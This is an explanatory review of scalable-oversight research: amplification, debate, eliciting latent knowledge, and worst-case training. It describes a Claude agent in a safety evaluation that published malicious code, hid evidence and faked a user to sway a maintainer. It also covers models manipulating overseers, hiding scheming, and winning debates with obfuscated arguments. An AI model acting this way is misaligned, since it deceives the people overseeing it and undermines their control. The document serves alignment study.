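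This type of prediction failure has the least evidence behind it. Developers train neural networks on data rather than weighing all short programs, and nobody has observed an attack of this kind. But the argument shows that a good record on past data is weak protection against a predictor with its own aims.

### Christiano's view of graders in November 2026

According to Field, Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton said at the Hinton Lectures that training on human ratings was "a temporary band-aid, not a cure". Hinton added that giving answers people like is different from pursuing the goals people intended.

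Christiano's example came from a safety evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. A Claude agent published malicious code while trying to complete a task, and a person who maintained the software was blocking it. The agent hid evidence of what it had done and created a fake user to persuade the maintainer that the request was reasonable. An agent that behaves like this creates errors in a person's judgment, rather than only exploiting the ones it finds.

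Christiano expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but he also thinks much stronger systems could arrive soon. He told Patel that there is about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go ahead at full speed without precautions. On that schedule, those few generations could pass before anyone finds a replacement for better graders.

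## How errors spread through the loop and what guarantees would stop them

Iterated amplification trains each model on answers that the previous model helped to produce, so a fault in one round can carry over into all the later ones. The argument that the method is safe is an induction, which starts from an aligned model and tries to show that no round spoils it. Write A₀ for the first model, A₁ for the second, and so on. The argument has three premises:

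1. A₀ is aligned.
2. If Aₙ is aligned, then so is Amplify(H, Aₙ), the person H working with copies of Aₙ.
3. If Amplify(H, Aₙ) is aligned, then so is Aₙ₊₁, the model distilled from it.

If all three hold, every model in the series is aligned, however capable it becomes. Developers never have to align a very powerful system all at once, because a slightly stronger aligned overseer trains each new model.

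The first premise requires a starting model so limited that people can check it thoroughly. The second requires H to combine well-meaning helpers without producing something harmful. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano gives the example of H asking one copy what the user wants and another what behaviour would be best according to those values. Both questions are innocent, but together they produce a plan that pursues a guess about the user's values, whether or not the user can still correct it. He thinks good sense alone won't prevent this, because H has to understand which kinds of search cause trouble. The third premise requires good behaviour to carry over to situations that were rare in training, and an overseer who knows enough about the new model to notice when it behaves badly.

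In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018), Stuart Armstrong argued that "preserving alignment" is not a valid concept, because a system is aligned only for certain tasks and certain powers. A spam filter, for example, is aligned as long as it can't influence who sends or receives messages. Each new model takes on bigger tasks and has more options than the last, so its good behaviour on the old tasks is little evidence of how it will behave on the new ones. Dividing the work into small tasks doesn't solve this, because whether an action is acceptable can depend on the whole situation. A copy that has to drive someone to a meeting may need to know whether the pigeon in the road is a common one or the last of its species, but telling every copy everything would defeat the purpose of dividing the work.

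Armstrong also describes how the loop could lead to manipulation. Suppose H asks several copies for a plan and stops once one offers a plan H likes. Distillation then trains the next model to produce plans that H accepts quickly. After a few rounds, the model may be extremely good at persuading H, who by then depends on the same model to check for manipulation.

### Small errors in a large tree

A large tree of copies may be unreliable even if each copy is almost always reliable. Suppose H splits a question in two, a copy splits each half in two again, and this continues until the tree has seven levels, for a total of 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 64 = 127 calls. If each call has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, the chance that all go right is 0.99¹²⁷, or about 28%.

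Now suppose that three copies answer each question and the majority wins. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies are wrong together:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

All 127 answers are then right about 96% of the time, at three times the cost. But this calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. If some questions defeat all three copies at once, voting doesn't help with those:

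| Share of a copy's errors that all three make together | Error per question after voting | Chance that all 127 are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03% | 96% |
| One tenth | 0.12% | 85% |
| Half | 0.51% | 52% |
| All | 1% | 28% |

A wrong date deep in the tree may change nothing. Christiano is more concerned about a copy that stops trying to help, because it can mislead the copies above it. If a decision depends on ten copies and each has a 1% chance of failing this way, the decision is compromised almost 10% of the time. The next model learns from such decisions. If the failure rate grows tenfold each round, a one-in-a-billion risk approaches certainty after about nine rounds.

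In 2016 Christiano proposed a countermeasure called reliability amplification. Three copies discuss a decision, each proposes an action, and each votes for every proposal it approves of. The group picks at random among the proposals with the most votes. If each copy has a 1% chance of being bad, the group contains one bad copy about 3% of the time and two only about 0.03% of the time. If a group with one bad copy chose blindly, it would pick the bad proposal a third of the time, so the overall failure rate would still be about 1%. The scheme helps only if good copies recognise bad proposals more often than chance. If they catch half of the bad proposals that a blind choice would have let through, the failure rate falls to about 0.5%, and the group can repeat the process.

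Engineers have long used majority votes to protect computers from faults, but a computation usually has one correct result, and a decision may have many good ones. Christiano imagines 99 good answers and one bad one. If copies with different good answers can't agree, the vote can't single out the bad one, and the error rate stays at 1%. In a long project, three good copies may also have three different plans, and choosing one copy's first step commits the group to a plan that the others may not be able to continue. If the bad copy is much cleverer than the good ones, it can also propose things whose dangers they don't see.

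The copies also spend time arguing instead of working on the problem. Suppose a round of amplification adds 5 units of capability and makes failures ten times as common, while each round of voting reduces capability by 2 units. If voting cuts failures tenfold, one round of each gives a net gain of 3 units at the same level of risk. If voting only halves failures, undoing the tenfold increase takes about 3.3 rounds and removes 6.6 units, for a net loss of 1.6. Christiano thought it quite plausible, but not certain, that some procedure yields a net gain in capability without adding risk.

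The problem is milder when a model learns from ratings instead of imitating answers. An overseer who fails 1% of the time changes an action's average rating by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a well-trained agent should still avoid anything that normally gets a terrible rating.

### Inputs that defeat every copy

Voting can't help when the question itself causes the failure. Christiano imagines an argument so clever that it would convince a copy of him to sabotage the group. If ten copies read the argument, it would convince all ten. He calls such an input an attack, and security amplification is the attempt to make attacks harder to find in every round.

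His method relies on limiting what each copy reads. He measures the complexity of a question by how unlikely it is to come up by chance:

complexity = −log₂(probability of picking the question at random)

The random process here is any way he himself might pick questions without meaning harm. A question with one chance in 1,000 of being picked has a complexity of about 10 bits. If the group can break every complex question into simpler ones, and the questions at the bottom are too simple to contain an attack, then an attack on the group has to be more complex than an attack on one person. Groups made of groups would be even harder to attack.

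By one definition, a part is simpler than the whole if it could have come from many different wholes. For example, the question "When did this happen?" could be part of an inquiry into the causes of the Great Depression or the consequences of the Spanish flu. Christiano estimates that if H divides each question into 16 parts, each part has to drop about 5 bits of information, so someone who saw only that part should have at most a 1 in 32 chance of guessing the original. He says there is "no way" that this is the right definition of complexity, and he expects a better one.

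People could test whether simple questions are safe. One person generating a question every 30 seconds during working hours would produce about 200,000 a year, and ten people would produce two million. Christiano thinks that searching deliberately for attacks would be 10 to 1,000 times as effective as generating questions at random, so a team could test the equivalent of 100 million random questions. He feels fairly safe relying on a set of that size (about 27 bits) containing no attack, and fairly unsafe relying on the same for 10³⁰ questions (about 100 bits).

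Limiting what each copy can read makes the group less capable. A person translating a French sentence relies on a feel for both languages that they can't explain or break into parts, so the translation gets worse if no copy may read the whole sentence. After enough rounds, the group may know no French at all and only recommend consulting a dictionary. Christiano accepts this and calls the result an impoverished overseer, who can answer only the billion most common questions. He hopes that enough copies of this overseer could still reason their way to anything, and that the system could learn facts and skills such as French from the outside world. Drawing on outside expertise brings back some of the risk but keeps it separate from the agent's training.

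Two prize-winning entries in *Prize for probable problems* criticized this plan. Wei Dai received $5,000 for arguing that corrigibility, like translation, may be hard to learn in small pieces. Eric Langlois received $3,000 for a comparison with computer security. Hackers can take over a program without changing its code, by feeding it data that makes it run fragments of that code in a new order. A group of copies that can answer general questions could probably carry out any computation too, so an input might make the group run a hostile program even though no single copy reads anything dangerous. Langlois added, crediting William Saunders, that copies that see very little are also less able to notice what is happening. Christiano later wrote that limiting what copies read, in the form he had proposed, can't provide security on its own, although he still found the basic approach plausible.

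### Whether imperfect copies can be safe

The induction also assumes that distillation produces faithful copies. In his 2018 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky called exact imitation the most interesting idea in the scheme. It would avoid a problem that affects most training. A developer can easily check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but not that it does nothing else, such as sending secret radio signals by switching the computer's memory on and off. An exact copy of a trustworthy programmer would leave out such hidden behavior, just as the programmer would.

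But he argued that imitating a person exactly is harder than outperforming them. Building a Go program that beats the nineteenth-century master Shusaku is easier than building one whose games a scholar couldn't tell from his. People are much cleverer than a pocket calculator, but they can't imitate one without pencil and paper. An AI system that could imitate people exactly would therefore have to be extremely capable, and developers would need to know how to make it safe before they could use it for the first step.

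If the copies are inexact, their safety depends on how they differ from the original. A copy that is exactly like Christiano but slightly less intelligent would probably be fine. A copy that merely passes for him in conversation could have any fault that people fail to detect. Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect the first kind of error. His comparison with the Chinese room also suggests that a system made of well-meaning copies may not itself be well-meaning.

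Christiano agreed that perfect imitation isn't realistic and said his approach doesn't depend on it. He expects the copies to "mess up all over the place", and wants their mistakes to make them less useful without giving them harmful aims. This requires an overseer who can recognise when a model's output serves some hidden purpose, and training that works even in the worst case. He told Yudkowsky that if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

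Christiano also expects corrigibility to correct small errors. As with approval-directed agents, a rough understanding of the overseer should be enough to make a model accept correction. Such a model would also act to make its successors understand the overseer better than it does, whereas a model with slightly wrong values would pass those values on. Christiano compares passing on fixed values to crossing a balance beam, and passing on corrigibility to walking along the bottom of a ravine.

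A small calculation shows how much this depends on the strength of the correction. Suppose that each round adds one unit of drift after removing a share c of the drift already there:

new drift = (1 − c) × old drift + 1

Without correction, drift reaches 20 after 20 rounds. If c is 30%, drift never exceeds about 3.3, and if c is 10%, it levels off near 10. If a model stops accepting correction once drift passes 5, drift still stays below that threshold indefinitely at 30%, but at 10% it passes 5 in the seventh round and then grows uncorrected.

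Nobody knows what c would be or how to measure drift. One critic imagines an AI system that helps two friends and resolves to keep obeying one of them unless he tries to hurt the other. Even if the exception never comes up and the system behaves as well as before, it is no longer corrigible. A commenter on *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* who explained Christiano's idea also warned that the idea's tolerance of errors might be illusory, and that learning corrigibility might turn out to be as hard as learning values.

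*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) tries to build corrigibility into an agent's goal rather than rely on training to produce it. Agents whose goals extend at most one step ahead are often corrigible, but they perform worse, and methods such as MONA recover only part of the lost performance. The paper describes a way to make nearly any goal corrigible without this loss. The agent predicts the reward it would get if it could prevent changes to its goal without penalty, and that prediction determines its reward when it accepts a change. The agent then has nothing to gain by resisting, but developers would still have to make sure that the trained model pursues the goal they wrote down.

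### Handing alignment research to a chain of AI systems

The same disagreement came up in February 2025, after safety researcher Joshua Clymer published *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, about replacing human safety researchers with AI agents. Yudkowsky asked how people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could train an AI system to produce good ones. He imagined a foundation that believes advanced AI is decades away and runs essay contests to find its own mistakes. Its judges always give the prize to someone who says there is even less to worry about. An AI system trained on their decisions would learn to be reassuring.

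Clymer answered with a version of iterated amplification. Developers first train a model to imitate a top researcher working for three months (his example was Yudkowsky). Copies of this model then build and check an imitation of the same researcher working for six months, and so on. Twelve doublings turn three months into about a thousand years. Each system has to judge only a slightly more capable successor, so it mainly has to rule out that the successor is behaving well only while it is being tested.

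Errors can add up over twelve handovers. If each has a 1% chance of an unnoticed failure, the whole chain succeeds 89% of the time. At 5%, that falls to 54%. Clymer accepts that errors might compound if nobody watches for them, but he expects faithful imitations to watch for them. They could, for example, create a varied population of copies that go wrong in different ways and can repair one another. He compares this self-correction to a ball rolling back to the bottom of a bowl.

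Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could train a model to play him without the model becoming dangerous. He compared the plan to people with an IQ of 60 controlling people with an IQ of 80, who control people with an IQ of 100, and so on up to 140. Clymer replied that the people at the start would have to trust the systems at the end rather than control them, and he thinks that trust can be passed on at each link in the chain.

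The chain then depends mostly on its first link, and another participant asked what developers should do if they catch the first model scheming. Training it not to show signs of scheming may only teach it to hide them. One suggestion was to discard the model and train another by a different method, using the detector only to accept or reject finished models. Suppose the detector catches 90% of schemers and never raises a false alarm. If half of all training runs produce a schemer, about 9% of the accepted models are schemers. If 90% of runs do, the share rises to about 47%. The remedy therefore works well only if training usually succeeds, and the developers may not know whether it does.

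When challenged on whether several short imitations can replace one long one, given Ought's poor results, Clymer said that he did not expect safety to scale efficiently this way and had used the scheme because it is simple to discuss. He expects developers to train AI systems mostly on tasks with checkable answers, then do a little training with scalable oversight, and then assess whether a system revises its views as sensibly as the most reasonable people do. This plan gives up most of the induction. It also leaves Yudkowsky's question largely open, because the developers still have to recognise sensible revisions in a subject where they can't tell good arguments from bad.

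### Training for the worst case

Ordinary training lowers the average error, but a system with a low average error can still fail disastrously on rare occasions. If a system makes a million decisions a day and one in a billion is catastrophic, it will cause a catastrophe about every three years. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than that, a developer would need about three billion random tests without a failure. Even then, random tests would not detect a model that misbehaves only in situations the tests never contain.

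Christiano does not think developers have to prevent every failure. He considers a system that acts foolishly in an unfamiliar situation less dangerous than one that competently pursues the wrong goal. He wants training to rule out competent pursuit of the wrong goal even in the worst case, and in 2018 he discussed several ways to try.

In adversarial training, an adversary searches for inputs that make the model fail, and developers train the model on what it finds. If this works, the model no longer fails on anything the adversary can find. Christiano illustrates the limit of this method by supposing that finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. A day of searching then finds 16 failures, a year finds 24, and a thousand years only 34. The real world will eventually produce failures that the search missed. AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022) discusses an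 early attempt by Ziegler's research group to train language models this way, in a setting where no computer program could determine what counted as a failure.

Some dangerous situations can't be faked in a test. For example, a model might misbehave only when it sees proof that it has escaped its developers' control, which no adversary can produce. Relaxed adversarial training lets the adversary work without a real input, for instance by altering the model's internal state to resemble what such an input would cause. The amplified overseer then estimates how likely the model is to do something catastrophic, and training reduces that estimate. This could cover situations that nobody can construct, but its reliability is limited by how well the overseer understands the model's internal workings.

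Hubinger notes that if the overseer inspects the model every time the training target changes, the overseer is always at least as strong as anything the model has learned to imitate. But the model may still become stronger than the overseer by finding a more compact way to do the same work. Even an overseer stronger than the model may miss a deception if deceptions are easier to hide than to find.

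Verification would give the strongest guarantee, a mathematical proof that no input makes the model behave badly. Such proofs are extremely hard to produce for large networks, and they require a precise definition of bad behaviour. Christiano suggests using a slow but trusted model of the overseer as the definition, and proving that the fast model never does anything the slow one would classify as catastrophic. Each verified model could then help define the standard for the next, but the first trusted model has to be obtained some other way.

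The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now aims for an estimate instead of a proof. A researcher there describes the hope that developers could record the structure that training adds to a model, use it to calculate the probability of catastrophic failure, and then train the model to lower that probability. The main advantage over judging a model by its behaviour alone is that developers would not need to see a catastrophe in testing first.

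### A theorem about imitation

Researchers have proven a guarantee for a simpler problem, learning to imitate a person without causing events that person would have avoided. Yudkowsky and Christiano had discussed a scheme that would train many predictors of a person and consult the person whenever the predictors disagreed. Yudkowsky worried that clever, dishonest predictors could make this require millions of samples. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) analyses a method of this kind.

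The imitator keeps a list of possible models of the person, who is called the demonstrator, and gives each model a weight that depends on how well it has predicted the demonstrator so far. It takes seriously every model whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. For each action, it uses the lowest probability that any of these models assigns. Whatever probability is left over is the chance that it asks the demonstrator to act instead. For the clerk who pays invoices, this might look as follows:

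| | Pay | Phone the supplier | Ask the clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 90% | 10% | |
| Model 2 | 80% | 20% | |
| Model 3 | 60% | 40% | |
| The imitator | 60% | 10% | 30% |

If one of the three models is correct, the imitator never takes an action by itself with a higher probability than the clerk would. A hostile hypothesis on the list can make it ask more often, but can't make it do anything the clerk would never do.

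The theorems require that the list of models, which may be infinite, include the correct one, and that α be smaller than w, the correct model's starting weight. The strongest results also require an action to have the same effect whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it. The theorems don't require the world to reset, so they allow for mistakes with permanent effects. Earlier theory covered only tasks that restart, such as driving where the agent gets a new car after every crash.

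Cohen and colleagues prove that the correct model stays among those taken seriously for ever with a probability of at least 1 − α/w. They also limit how often the imitator asks. If m is the number of possible actions, then on average

sum of (chance of asking)³ over all time ≤ m(24/w + 12)/α³

The imitator may go on asking for ever, but less and less often. Finally, as long as the correct model stays on the short list, events that are very unlikely under the demonstrator remain unlikely under the imitator. If an event has a tiny probability p when the demonstrator makes all t decisions, its probability with the imitator is at most roughly

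t²s / (ln(1/p))³

where s is the limit on asking given above.

These limits are extremely loose. With two possible actions, a starting weight of 1% and an α of 0.01%, the last formula falls below 100% over 1,000 decisions only for events that the demonstrator would cause with a probability of less than 1 in 10^7,000,000. There is also up to a 1% chance (α/w) that the correct model drops out and the guarantee lapses, which is far too high when the result could be a catastrophe. Making α ten times smaller lowers that figure tenfold but raises the limit on how often the system asks the demonstrator a thousandfold.

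In a small simulation, the method did much better than the limits require. The imitator considered about half a million possible models of a travel agent and took over her job of choosing restaurants for three fussy clients. Over 32,768 time steps, of which roughly 12,300 called for a recommendation, it asked her about 487 times on average. No client left in any of the 20 runs. If all the models start with equal weight, the theorem would have allowed a total of about 2 × 10⁵⁰.

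Cohen and colleagues say the main weaknesses are that the list must include a correct model and that α must be chosen well. No computer model of a person is exactly right. The demonstrator also has to be available to act whenever the imitator asks, while Christiano's random sampling lets a person take a week. The theorem also covers only one distillation. A person working with a new set of helpers is a new demonstrator, so the assumptions have to hold again in every round, and the imitator will copy whatever faults amplification has introduced.

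### A guarantee for weaker overseers

A newer result avoids the need for a correct model by watching what happens. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, let a strong agent propose actions and score them by its own preferences. Several weaker overseers, which can be smaller models or simple rules, also score each action. Their scores count only through how far they differ from those they give a safe fallback, such as doing nothing. The system takes the action with the highest value of

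agent's score − λ × (total difference from the fallback)

A larger λ means more caution. After each action, the system checks whether it caused a violation, which counts as 1 (no violation counts as 0), and adjusts λ:

new λ = λ + step size × (violation − target rate)

With a target of 5% and a step size of 1, each violation raises λ by 0.95 and each safe action lowers it by 0.05. One violation therefore cancels 19 safe actions, which pushes the long-run rate towards one in 20 or lower. Overman and Bayati prove that the average converges to at most the target, even if an opponent chooses the situations. The overseers don't have to understand the agent or agree with one another. In a modified test of software repair, weaker overseers constrained a stronger agent that had been deliberately misaligned. In a set of text-based games, the method greatly reduced unethical actions while keeping most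 of the reward. Violation rates came close to the targets in both experiments.

The proof assumes that the fallback is safe and that someone will recognise each violation after it happens. Either assumption may fail when people can't judge the work. The guarantee also concerns the rate of violations, and the system becomes more careful only after one has occurred. This is suitable for mistakes that a developer can undo, such as a faulty change to a program, but it gives no protection against a catastrophic first violation.

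## Whether the overseer can know what the model knows

Overman and Bayati's guarantee requires the overseer to recognise every violation, which is impossible if the model knows something relevant that the overseer doesn't. Christiano uses the term "informed oversight" for the requirement that the overseer know such things.

Suppose a developer trains a model to paint original pictures, and a judge scores each one. The model copies an obscure painting from its training data with a few changes, and the judge, who doesn't recognize it, gives it a high score. The judge may be a better painter and critic than the model, but that skill doesn't help the judge detect the copying. To detect it reliably, the judge would have to know every painting the model might copy, even though the model needs to remember only one.

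Giving the judge the training data doesn't guarantee that the judge will know what the model knows either. The model learned by adjusting billions of numbers to fit that data, and a judge searching the same data could miss some of what the model learned. The overseer doesn't have to understand the whole model, only the facts it has learned. This is easy for a straight line fitted to house prices, because anyone who reads the slope knows what the model has learned. Nobody can read a large neural network that way. Rejecting every action the overseer doesn't fully understand would rule out nearly all of them, since even harmless actions have consequences that nobody has traced.

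*Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* tries to solve this with a penalty that grows as the chance of detection shrinks. If the judge can compare each picture with only 1,000 of a million known paintings, it has a 0.1% chance of catching a copy. With a reward of 1 for an accepted picture and a penalty of 1,000 for a detected copy, the average reward for copying is 0.999 − 1 = −0.001, which removes the incentive to copy.

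This requires the model to know the odds of being caught. A model that learns only by trial and error could submit 500 copies and still have a 61% chance of never being caught. False alarms also become more harmful. If the comparison wrongly flags one original in 10,000, every honest picture loses a tenth of its expected reward.

### Ascription universality

Christiano's more general answer is to require that the amplified overseer know everything the model can be said to know. *Towards formalizing universality* calls a question-answering system "ascription universal" if it is better informed than any particular simpler computation. Computations have no explicit list of beliefs, so someone has to ascribe beliefs to them, as when we say that a thermostat "thinks" the room is cold.

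Let A be the overseer, C the simpler computation and X some quantity of interest, such as the probability that a painting is a copy. The condition is roughly

E[ X | A's estimate, C's estimate ] = A's estimate

Under this condition, anyone who learned both estimates would adopt A's. The condition fails if A's estimate of the chance of a copy is 2% and C's workings imply 99%, because seeing C's estimate would change a sensible person's mind.

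If the condition held, a model could not gain by doing something it knew to be bad. Suppose the overseer rewards each action by how good it expects the action to be, and the model picks one action over another because the reward is higher. The overseer then expects the chosen action to be better, and we should agree, since nobody is better informed than the overseer. A plan to trick the overseer would also fail, because the overseer would know about the plan if the model did. Christiano believes that the alignment of iterated amplification largely depends on whether HCH meets this condition.

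The condition is hard to state exactly because it depends on how we translate a model's computation into knowledge. Under a contrived enough translation, the pebbles on a beach encode the factors of an enormous number, and no overseer could match what the beach "knows". If the translation has to be very strict, a model whose concepts differ from ours would count as knowing nothing. The definition therefore has to rely on someone's judgment about which translations are reasonable.

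It also has to specify whose expectation E is. A proof needs a simple set of beliefs, so it might show only that someone who knew little chemistry would expect the system to behave well, which would not reassure a chemist. Christiano thought the right definition would depend on what people wanted to use it for.

Even with a good definition, the overseer would still face hard cases. A predictor with its own aims can make only true statements for a long time before it misleads anyone, so the overseer has to find out why its past statements were true.

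### The diamond in the vault

In December 2021 ARC recast the problem in a report, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In the report's example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the security camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the owner chooses actions whose predicted video shows the diamond in place. A thief could defeat this method by fixing a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera. The system may well represent the thief and the photograph internally, because they explain what the camera will show.

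The owner therefore trains a second component, the reporter, to read the system's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People supply the training answers, but two different kinds of reporter fit those answers. The direct translator reports what the system knows, and the human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would say.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
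|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Diamond | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A thief takes the diamond in plain view | Empty stand | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief takes it behind a photograph | Diamond | Safe (wrong) | Gone | Safe |

More labels may not help. If people label 10,000 cases correctly, both reporters get a perfect score. If 50 of the cases fooled the people who labelled them, the translator appears to make 50 mistakes and the simulator none, so training favours the simulator. Deleting the doubtful cases only makes the scores equal again. More careful labellers make fewer mistakes, but a simulator can learn to predict their labels too, and it will still be wrong about any case that fools them.

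A model trained to predict human judgment is a human simulator by design. It can be a very good one if it is trained on slow verdicts from people with plenty of help, but it still reports what those people would conclude, which may leave out things the model knows. Ascription universality would close this gap by ensuring that those people conclude whatever the model knows.

ARC looked for a training method that would produce the translator even in the worst case, so one plausible counterexample was enough to reject a proposal. For example, a developer could favour simple reporters, but if the system's concepts are very unlike ours, translating them may be more complicated than modelling a person. Favouring fast reporters seems more promising, because simulating careful thought takes a lot of computation and looking up a fact might not. But a difficult translation could also be slow, and a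 simulator could take shortcuts. ARC received 197 proposals in a prize contest in early 2022 and paid $274,000 for partial progress.

Experimental results have been better than the worst case. In 2023 Alex Mallen and colleagues trained language models to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity could usually still recover the right answer, even on questions harder than those used to train the classifiers. But the researchers had planted the errors, and people could check the answers. ARC worries about knowledge that people can't check and that a model may store in unfamiliar terms.

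ARC's later work on the structure that training adds to a model is unfinished, but it may help here too. One hope is to notice when the diamond appears on camera for an unusual reason, without having to translate what the model knows.

### Debate, and arguments that nobody can refute

Debate is meant to get the missing fact from a second model. Two models argue for opposing answers, and a human judge rewards the winner. An opponent trained on the same pictures could name the painting that the first model had copied, and the judge would only have to compare the two pictures.

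*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. The reviewing model claims that one function returns the wrong value. The coding model traces through the function, the reviewer objects to one library call, and the coding model cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the company runs a different version of the library. The judge can check the version number without understanding the rest of the program.

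Debate works if the honest debater can find the flaw in the other's argument. Irving told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that Beth Barnes found this was not always possible in experiments at OpenAI. People debated the answers to physics problems before a judge who had not seen the problems. Barnes found several ways to cheat and changed the rules to stop each one, until she found one she could not stop. A dishonest debater could give a long, complicated argument that was wrong somewhere, although neither debater knew where. The honest debater could say only that there was probably a mistake, and the dishonest one would then ask why nobody could point to it.

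Prime numbers provide a clean example of these obfuscated arguments. Let x be the product of two huge primes. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that x is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. A dishonest debater claims that x is prime, divides the numbers below x into ranges, and claims that no range contains a factor. The opponent picks a range, the debater divides it again, and so on. Both debaters know that the argument is wrong, but neither can show it because they don't know which range contains a factor. If there are a million ranges at the bottom and only one contains a factor, an opponent who has to guess has a one-in-a-million chance of picking it.

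Amplification has the same weakness even when the model is honest. A person who doesn't know the quick test might give each of a million copies of the model a range of numbers and ask whether it contains a factor of x. Every copy finds none and answers no. The copies are right 99.9999% of the time, but their combined answer, that x is prime, is wrong. Distillation would then teach the next model that answer. Irving thinks any form of scalable oversight could have this problem once models pass the level at which people can reliably supervise them, and he said in the summer of 2026 that nobody had a good solution.

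### Protocols that penalise fragile arguments

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras offered a partial answer in 2024 called doubly efficient debate. The debaters have to write out the whole argument in steps a person could judge, though the person judges only a few. An honest debater can then always win without enormous computing power. The drawback is that a coding model would have to document how every part of its program works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. This gives up the main advantage of debate, which was that debaters had to expand only the part in dispute.

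*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) achieves something similar with one model and no opponent. It needs special conditions, for example that the conclusion would still hold if a small share of the human judgments behind it were wrong. The computation also has to be fixed in advance.

Prover-estimator debate keeps the step-by-step expansion. One model, Alice, divides her claim into subclaims. The other, Bob, estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true, but doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim until a person judges the last step. Alice's reward is larger the further off Bob's estimate was, provided she has the direction right.

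Suppose Alice divides a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither model can tell which. Bob says that exactly one is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice can't exploit the flaw because she can't find it. Whichever subclaim she picks is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only 10 points. If she does the same at the next level, he will be off by about one point.

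Bob could also use low estimates to defeat a true argument that fails if any one step does. Alice therefore needs an argument with some slack, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being changed from its correct answer,

probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

The errors may be correlated in any way. If Alice needs all q subclaims to be true, ρ equals q, so an argument that a number has no factor in any of a million ranges is extremely fragile. If she claims that most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do, ρ is about 4.

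Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice with a stable argument can beat any Bob if she knows the correct answer to every subclaim. They also prove that an honest Bob with about as much computing power as a dishonest Alice can beat her on average, even if her argument is unstable. True claims that have only fragile arguments get rejected, so a lack of stability makes the method less useful rather than less safe. Three of the researchers found and corrected an error in the definition of stability in an early version of the main theorem.

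The conditions are demanding: with ρ = 4 and three levels of subclaims, the theorem guarantees a correct answer at least 95% of the time only if suitable arguments exist for all but about 0.004% of questions. "Comparable" is also a generous description of the computing power involved, because the bound on Bob's work grows with q × 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims at each step. That factor is 128 for two subclaims and about 11 billion for ten.

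*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) improved on this with a simpler protocol. Alice divides her claim into subclaims and states which are true. Bob can either show that her argument is too fragile, in which case she loses, or continue with one of the subclaims. He picks the subclaim at random, using probabilities he can calculate from the form of the argument.

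Say that Alice's claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it. If she is lying, at most 49 really do, so the more support she claims, the more lies she has to tell and the sooner Bob finds one:

| Papers that Alice says support her | How many of those must be false | ρ | Debates Bob needs on average, at most, with three such levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 125,000 |
| 60 | 11 | 5.5 | 162 |
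| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 59 |
| 90 | 41 | 2.2 | 11 |

Checking everything would mean examining 99³, or about 970,000, claims at the bottom level.

In this protocol, honesty is the best strategy for both models whatever the other does, whereas Bob's winning strategy in the earlier protocol depended on Alice's. The guarantee also now covers each individual question, instead of holding on average over many questions. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

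They also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box that returns answers. The number of queries needed to find the flaw grows as ρ to the power of the number of levels, so an argument that is fragile at every level would take too many queries to check. Doing better would require knowing something about how people's judgments relate to one another.

### When the human checker makes mistakes

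*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes a protocol that allows for human mistakes. One model defends a claim, and a person runs a series of checks on the claim, rejecting it if any check fails and accepting it once enough have passed. Each check must have a known chance of exposing a false claim, no matter how the model answers.

One such check, due to Rūsiņš Freivalds, tests whether two large grids of numbers (matrices) have been multiplied correctly. The checker multiplies by a random list of zeros and ones instead of redoing the whole calculation, and a wrong product passes at most half the time. Five passes would leave at most a 3% chance of accepting a wrong product, if the checker never slipped. A person who does slip needs more checks, and each one is another opportunity to reject a correct answer by mistake:

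| Checks the person gets wrong | Checks needed to accept at most 5% of wrong products | Correct products accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 95% |
| 5% | 6 | 74% |
| 10% | 6 | 53% |

Smaller checks therefore help only if each one is easier by enough to make up for there being more of them. The paper derives conditions under which a series of small checks meets both error targets but one large check with the same total effort does not. It tests the procedure only with language models in the human's role.

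Fragile claims are also a problem here. The paper's main example is an organiser who checks a conference schedule for conflicts by picking one requirement at random. If there are 500 requirements and one is violated, each check has a 1 in 500 chance of finding the violation. The organiser would need about 1,500 random checks for a 95% chance of finding it, three times as many as checking every requirement once.

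### Yudkowsky and Irving in August 2026

Yudkowsky and Irving debated scalable oversight for 90 minutes at ILIAD III, an alignment conference. In *Transcript*, published by gustaf (2026), they begin by taking turns stating beliefs while the listener raises or lowers a hand to show how strongly he disagrees. Yudkowsky said that aligning superintelligence was beyond "current human institutions or their close neighbors", and Irving indicated high disagreement.

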